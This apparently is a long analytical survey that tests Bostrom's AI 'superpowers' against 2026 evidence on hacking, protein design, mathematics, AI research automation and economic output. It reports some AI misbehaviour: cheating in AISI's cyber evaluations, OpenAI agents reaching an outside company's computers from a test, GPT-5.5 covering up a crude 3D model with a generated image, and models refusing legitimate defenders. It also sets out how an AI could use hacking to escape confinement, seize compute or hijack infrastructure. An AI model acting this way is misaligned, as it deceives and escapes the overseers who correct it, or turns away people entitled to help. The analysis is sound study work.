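In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. On the faster trend, a model released about six months after Sonnet 4.5 would be expected to manage tasks of around 40 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that AISI thought would take an expert more than eight hours.

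General capability did not show the same jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, kept rising at about the same rate as it had since 2024. Programming is a closer comparison because it shares skills with hacking. From METR's data, AISI calculates that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to four months. Mythos Preview was therefore close to the software trend but far above the hacking trend, which is the clearest sign so far that one of Bostrom's abilities can improve at its own rate.

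It could also be a sign that the hacking measure is narrow. A score based on one kind of task will vary more around its trend than an average of many tests. AISI has only six tasks longer than eight hours and few human timings for them. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell how far beyond that the best models could go. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and such limits affect how fast models appear to improve. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could inflate some scores.

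These weaknesses make the size of the jump uncertain, but they can't account for all of it, because the network simulations, which use different tasks and much larger budgets, improved over the same months. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems in the company's test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hacking probably did pull ahead of general capability in 2026. But it had kept pace with programming until then, so it looks more like a skill that grew unusually fast from a shared base than one that develops independently.

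### OpenAI's Critical level

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model qualifies for this level if it can either find unknown flaws in a range of well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

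Astra first got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Since old flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both with extra protection. In each, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a successful attack. These results led OpenAI to its conclusion, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

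OpenAI was judging its own product, but AISI's later work on Zero Energy supports the rating for both Astra models, as Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports.

The Critical level describes what a model can do to today's well-protected systems, and any number of models can reach it. A superpower in Bostrom's sense depends on how the hacker compares with everyone else, so the Critical level is not a superpower. If defenders used Astra to repair every flaw it could find, Astra would be as skilled as before but would have far fewer ways into their systems.

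### Defenders with the same models

Some defenders have started using AI to find flaws. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says the British government is finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*. AISI used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. OpenAI began reporting the two unknown flaws from its Astra test to the software's maintainers.

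Safeguards can hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever makes it. Many defenders found that models often refused to help them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of access can give defenders a head start over attackers who have only the public version. The evidence so far is that AI helps defenders find flaws sooner, which doesn't yet show that fewer attacks succeed.

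Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it on the affected computers. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the NCSC told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave," a surge of urgent updates. If an organization learns of two flaws a week and takes a week to repair each one, it has two unrepaired flaws at any time, on average. If AI raises the flow to 20 a week, it will have 20 unrepaired flaws on average, and to keep the number at two it would have to cut the repair time to about 17 hours. After Zero Energy, the NCSC similarly advised repairing flaws within hours instead of days, a target that many organizations are far from meeting.

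Old industrial equipment may be difficult to update or unable to run modern protections, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. If the equipment can't be updated, finding a flaw sooner only gives its defender a reason to disconnect or replace it. A company that can automatically update every copy of its browser is in a much better position. The same improvement in AI can therefore favor the defender of one system and the attacker of another.

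Defenders' head start is also getting shorter. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on separate tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on the simulated networks. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

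A lag of half a year makes it hard for one system to keep a superpower in hacking, since others soon have similar skills. But this also increases the number of capable attackers, so the world isn't safer in every respect. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, physical operations and insiders. A system would need more than skill with software to gain an advantage there.

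### What an attacker can do with a flaw

Bostrom suggests that an AI could use hacking to seize computing power, escape confinement, steal money, and hijack infrastructure or military robots. Of these, escape depends least on abilities other than hacking. If only software confines a system, one flaw in that software may be enough to let it out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached an outside company's computers from within a test.

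Hacking can also provide computing power, because control of a computer includes the use of its processor. But a large AI model needs many specialized chips, and their owners are likely to notice when expensive machines slow down or start doing unfamiliar work. A security flaw is enough to use a stolen data center for an hour, but training a better model takes longer, so it also requires secrecy or owners who are slow to react.

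Getting into a network often involves people too. AISI says that a real attacker would have to gain initial access and then avoid or outpace the defenders (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, exploitation of remote services, misuse of valid accounts, or phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a false message. Phishing is social manipulation, so part of what looks like hacking ability in the real world is persuasion. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate starting points inside and outside the network, which should show how much harder the attack is when the attacker must first gain access.

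Stealing money takes more planning. An attacker inside a bank's network still has to move funds somewhere it controls before the bank can reverse the payment, and then spend them without being traced. That requires knowledge of financial procedures and probably human accomplices. An AI could also earn money lawfully by reporting flaws to the many software companies that pay rewards for them. It would need little besides its skill at finding flaws, although a person or company would normally have to hold the account. As more people use the same models to look for flaws, each discovery is likely to earn less.

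For infrastructure, the most relevant test is Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested. The later version succeeded in three of ten attempts, again without defenders, whereas real operators could shut equipment down or run it by hand.

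Disrupting a service is also much easier than controlling it. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left some of its online services down for days, but stopping a service does not give an attacker the ability to run it. To hijack a power grid or a fleet of military robots, a system would have to understand how they work, give useful orders and keep the owners from taking back control. Those are mainly problems of planning and dealing with opponents, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has an opponent who responds.

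## Technology research, and AI systems that improve AI

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. In Box 6 (p. 98), Bostrom describes an AI that uses its technology research superpower to solve the protein folding problem. In 2020, six years after his book appeared, the AI company DeepMind largely solved one part of the problem with AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold has none of the other abilities on Bostrom's list, such as planning, persuading people, breaking into computers or improving AI.

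DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. The organizers knew the shapes from laboratory work but withheld them from entrants. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organizers regarded scores above 90 as roughly equivalent to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold had learned from some 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over half a century, and few problems in technology come with so many correct answers to learn from.

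### From predicting shapes to designing proteins

The AI in Box 6 can write DNA for proteins that each do a particular job in a complex chemical process, which takes more than predicting protein shapes. A designer has to decide what shape could do the job and then find a sequence that folds into it. The designer can use AlphaFold to check whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended, but not to decide which shape to aim for. Even if the shape is correct, cells may not produce the protein in quantity, or it may clump together.

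Protein design and protein structure prediction also have separate histories. In 2003, David Baker's research group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, long before anyone could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins. In 2024, Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in chemistry for design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for prediction.

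Specialist models can now propose new proteins as well as predict their shapes, but experts usually spend days or weeks running these models and choosing among the results. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude did this work with little human help. Claude had to design small proteins that latch onto a given target, as many drugs do. It chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran the specialist models and selected 30 designs per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

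| Setup | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Typical design project | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, separate 24-hour sessions for each target | 35.1% |

Claude produced at least one working binder for 14 of 15 targets, and results for a sixteenth were inconclusive. Each target had nearly three times as much computing time in the separate sessions, so focusing on one problem may not explain all of the improvement in the last row.

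It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to Claude, because no human team worked with the same models, instructions and computing budget. The figure for typical projects also covers many different targets and designers. A closer comparison is Adaptyv's earlier competition for the protein RBX1, in which 3.7% of entries bound, compared with 40% of Mythos Preview's designs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that the results are Anthropic's own and have not been peer reviewed, although the outside tests make them more credible. Adaptyv says the targets came from its earlier competitions, hackathons and benchmark. Researchers had already studied most of them closely, but Anthropic included two novel ones to test Claude where it could not draw on earlier successes.

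The protein experiment fits Bostrom's doubt that a narrow engineering AI would be much use by itself. The specialist models encoded far more knowledge about proteins than Claude did, but Claude did the planning and selection that had previously required a person. Fortune (2026) similarly contrasts AlphaFold, which solved one problem, with agents that take over analysis and coordination throughout a laboratory.

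Binding is also a much simpler function than the jobs proteins do in Box 6, and a working binder is only the first step towards a drug. Suppose a device needs ten new proteins, and each design works 27% of the time, independently of the others. If the designer picked one design for each part and tested nothing, all ten would work about twice in a million tries. If a laboratory could test 30 designs for each part, it would find a full set of working parts more than 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that every part is equally hard to design, but in Anthropic's experiment, none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it. A device that needed such a part would fail however well the other nine worked.

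### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematicians can check a result without a laboratory, so research in mathematics can move much faster. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of them, though some groups contain several results or several proofs of the same result. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

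OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs in Lean. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that other manuscripts had no Lean version, and that OpenAI acknowledged they might contain problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, gives the closest figure to a count: a company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification. If full verification means a complete proof in Lean, about half of the results had one when they were released.

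Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That is 2.4% of the total, but it includes only the faults that OpenAI found that quickly.

Outside experts have confirmed much less than the size of the release might suggest. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI said the collection included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes this as confirmation, but International Business Times reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings. No outside experts had confirmed the most ambitious claims when they appeared. These include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can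 solve even approximately. The clearest acceptance since then has come from Epoch AI, which counted many of the proofs as solutions to conjectures on its Erdős list.

Checking the rest could take more than 15 years of one expert's time, if half of the 372 groups need a human referee and each group takes a month. Some of the papers are also very badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean version can show that such a proof is correct, but other mathematicians may still be unable to learn a method from it.

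Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that the person who maintains the list of problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The later proofs raise a different question of credit. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

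### The disputed enzyme discovery

A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. On September 23 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its agents had been looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences beside one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

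Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but had shared drafts and findings with Claude while using it for writing, programming and other tasks. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, compares the two projects.

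| Step | Anthropic's project | Mestre's account of his group's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the enzymes | Agents, starting from five examples that scientists gave them | Mestre found them in 2022 |
| Noticing the repeats | One agent | Over a year before the announcement |
| Finding RNA from the repeats in infected microbes | Agents, using data from a 2022 experiment | The same data, about a year earlier |

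Anthropic's scientists chose the kind of enzyme to look for and did all the laboratory experiments. The agents wrote their own search software and decided which leads to follow. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude recognized the surrounding pattern, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

Mestre suspects Anthropic trained later versions of Claude on what he had shared. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and its biologists had no access to them. No one has established that his work influenced the search. If it did, the agents may have known roughly what to look for. Otherwise, they repeated in less than a day a finding that had taken an expert group much longer, which would be impressive evidence of research ability even though they came second. The full prompts and records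 of the agents' work could help outsiders decide which explanation is right.

Even a full account of the search would not show what the system does. Anthropic says its first experiments suggest that the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is. But Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results don't yet demonstrate gene editing. Thousands more agents could search for similar patterns, but learning what this system does requires experiments on viruses and cells.

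### How much AI research AI now leads

Bostrom expects a system with the intelligence amplification superpower to acquire all the others, so AI's ability to do AI research matters more to his argument than its ability in biology or mathematics. Anthropic tracks this with its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's own AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any bias in how they judge Claude's contribution would affect it. Over the same period, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

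Those two findings are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. The calculation leaves out Claude's help on projects that people lead, which could raise the speed further. It also assumes that people would otherwise have done Claude's share of the work. If agents mostly run extra experiments that people would have skipped, their share could rise a lot with little effect on progress.

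### When AI research would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of making discoveries might grow faster than the automated researchers' ability.

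In their model, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

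a × r × b > 1

Here a is the percentage by which efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and b is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate b at 6.5. The remaining term, r, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability. With these values, r has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

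Gaining a point takes about 15% more efficiency, and since discoveries get harder, keeping up the pace from there takes about 15% more research effort. At the threshold, the better model supplies exactly that much extra effort, so progress continues at the same rate. If it supplies more, progress speeds up.

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the earlier model gave researchers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the survey answers probably overstated the gain.

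This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 19% per point, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The return could also be lower than estimated, because making people more productive does not increase the supply of chips for experiments. If human work accounts for a third of research effort, in line with one estimate of researchers' share of the cost of developing models, then in a model of this kind, making people four times as productive would raise total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

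Their model also allows AI research to accelerate while most other abilities do not. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. Whether the broad ones accelerate too depends on how well more efficient algorithms continue to improve them. If an AI system needs scarce data to get better at some practical task, it may improve more slowly at that task even while its progress in AI research speeds up. Bostrom's growth equation cannot represent this difference because it has only a single quantity.

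Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computation by 45%. Even infinite efficiency would reduce it by only half, and any further reduction would require improving the other process.

### Two papers that failed review

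AI agents have already beaten human experts at some narrow research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster, where an agent can improve a score by trial and error. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on much less defined tasks. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't have found the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

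Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on each of two questions, with $3,000 for its own computation and additional money for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data was built to handle. Claude could delegate work to subagents and request reviews from other AI systems.

The agents completed the engineering without help on the research. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

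But both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents discarded promising ideas after small, weak tests. In one project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the work, it added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of starting again. In the other project, the agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, despite explicit instructions.

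Neither agent ran out of resources. Each used less than half of its $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours early although its own reviewer had just rejected it. In a further run on the second question, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly. Despite this difference in spending, both models produced underpowered experiments and no substantial new contribution.

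Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some project leaders, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team has published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can check its interpretation. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test several. It could not use Claude Fable 5 for this experiment because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

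Another measurement is more favorable to AI judgment. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, good individual decisions don't guarantee a good project. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, many of the agents' steps were sensible, but the work failed because they never reconsidered its overall direction.

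### Bottlenecks, and whether AI can relieve them

If judgment is a bottleneck in AI research, better automatic reviewers might help. A developer could use a reliable reviewer to choose the best of a thousand papers, or train agents to write papers that it would accept. In the two NeurIPS projects, the agents' main AI reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that human experts later found. But every draft deserved rejection, so we can't tell from these projects whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one. Lean, which checks formal proofs, partly solves this problem in mathematics, but most AI research has no equivalent.

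Computing power is a separate limit, because an AI that proposes ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024, and the final training of its models used only 10%. Running AI systems as researchers also takes computing power, some of which could otherwise go to experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

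Better software may not make up for a shortage of chips. Some new algorithms bring large gains only when developers train very large models. In an extreme case, capability stops rising once better algorithms need more computing power than is available. Other improvements can bring only limited gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can at most double its speed.

The reply is that better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their model and find that the loops can sustain acceleration even when the algorithmic loop is too weak to do so alone. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. But AI companies have mostly paid for this expansion with investors' money, and building data centers also requires electricity, land and permission. Local opposition led to the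 cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Physical tests are harder to speed up, as the protein experiment shows. At a success rate of 12.5%, a laboratory must test eight designs on average to get one binder, and at 35% it must test fewer than three. Better design therefore saves a lot of laboratory work but much less time, because the laboratory tests many designs at once and each round still takes weeks.

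AI can also shorten the wait between experiments. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical sample, and within 25 minutes it returned an analysis that closely matched the laboratory's own. The laboratory's report had taken four days, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements. Much of the delay probably came from samples and reports waiting in queues. An AI that is always available could remove this kind of delay even if it were no better at chemistry than the people it helped. But it could not make cells grow faster or reveal a drug's long-term effects in a week.

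### Whether the other abilities have followed

No AI yet has Bostrom's intelligence amplification superpower, so nobody has tested his claim that such a system could acquire all the others. Existing models have not gained abilities in the order his claim might suggest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was among the models that out-persuaded champion debaters, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research. Forecasting bots had also closed most of their gap with professionals by that spring. People developed these systems with some help from AI, and the systems did not need to become leading AI researchers first.

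Skill at AI research may have contributed more to the improvements since then. The models' hacking ability improved especially quickly in 2026, while AI was taking over more of the programming and experiments at the companies that make them. But these companies also increased their computing power, collected more data and hired more people, and no published comparison separates the effects. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though people had chosen the project.

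A more capable model can still do worse on some tasks. In the protein experiment, Opus 4.8 designed working binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why. Claude succeeded on the other targets by using specialist models that people had already built. This is a quicker way for it to gain an ability than redesigning itself, but it works only where such models exist.

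Persuasion would be a good test of Bostrom's claim, because training for it has required tens of thousands of conversations with real people. If an AI could recognize that it lacked this skill, obtain the evidence it needed and train a more persuasive successor without people directing the work, it would have turned skill at AI research into skill at social manipulation.

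## Economic productivity: from more code to more value

Economic productivity matters to Bostrom's argument because it brings wealth, which can pay for hardware, services and influence. With that wealth, an AI might be able to buy abilities it cannot build for itself. Software is the best field for studying how skill leads to wealth, because AI has advanced further there than in most paid work and programmers' tools record nearly everything programmers do.

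### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed change to a program that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers.

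The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, although productive developers may also use AI more. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

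The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a company can also keep its merge rate steady by reviewing code less carefully, and developers reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault.

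The company did check code less carefully, at least by hand. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but the 12% gain in older ones was not statistically significant.

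### From lines of code to downloads

Customers don't buy pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effect of AI tools further, from writing code to shipping it, using data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools without it appearing in the data. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

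| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The increase shrinks most at the first step, from lines of code to files, perhaps partly because AI writes longer code for the same job. The other large drop is between pull requests and projects. The company that He and colleagues studied had set its target just before that drop.

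The figures for commits and releases cover slightly different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Commits still rose by 140% when those agents are excluded, so most of the gap between commits and releases remains.

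Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications has broadly risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four. A growing share had almost no users. The extra applications may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the value.

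Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly more code substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, at 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and people put in the same effort as before at the next stage, output there rises by a factor

G = [θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

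where θ is the percentage gain at the later stage from the first 1% gain at the earlier one. With θ at 0.5, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Unlimited code would still raise it by only 26%. As in Amdahl's law, the part that has not improved sets the limit. Developers can relax the limit by spending the time they save on reviewing and testing, and AI that could do those jobs reliably would remove it.

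### Selling a finished job

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced a test made from 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined price at $144,000. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. It succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's.

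The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. Less than a year later, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These are the latest published scores, and newer models would probably do better.

AI models score much higher on tests of separate tasks. OpenAI's GDPval sets assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief, and supplies all the necessary background. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching professionals on it in 2025. That year, no agent could complete even 3% of the freelance projects. The difference in breadth explains only part of this gap, because the freelance projects also include a lot of 3D design, video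 and audio, which current models handle poorly.

The average price of a freelance project is about $600, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. At a 15.8% success rate, an agent that took every project, spent the full $150 and was paid only for acceptable work would earn about $95 per project and lose $55. If it could predict which projects it would complete and took only those, it would earn $600 for every $150 it spent. These figures assume that successful projects pay the average price and that every project uses the full $150, though many cost less. Even so, much of the commercial value of a 15.8% success rate depends on knowing in advance which projects will succeed.

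Agents are not yet good at this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and added a second agent to criticize it. GPT-5.5 covered up a crude model of a bathroom by supplying a realistic picture from an image generator. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did.

Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the job is, so Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research, where they had to gather the background themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and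 GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. Work of that quality may still take an employee hours to repair. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff.

### Why the gains come late, and whether new firms can avoid the wait

Turning skill into output depends on other people. A company may need several approvals before it changes a product, and much of what its staff know is not written down anywhere an AI could read it. Customers have limited time to try new things and may not trust an unfamiliar supplier. The law requires a licensed engineer to sign some designs and a regulator to approve new drugs, however quickly an AI produced them.

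Earlier technologies also needed further investment before they raised productivity. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which made firms more productive only where they also reorganized work and trained people. Electrification followed a similar course. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the work.

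A firm built around AI might not have to wait, because it has no old layout to replace. The larger gains in newer codebases fit this idea, although those codebases also use more modern programming languages. So does Sumner's translation of Bun, where one person could supervise dozens of agents with a large test suite doing most of the checking. Founding a software company also takes far less time than building a factory.

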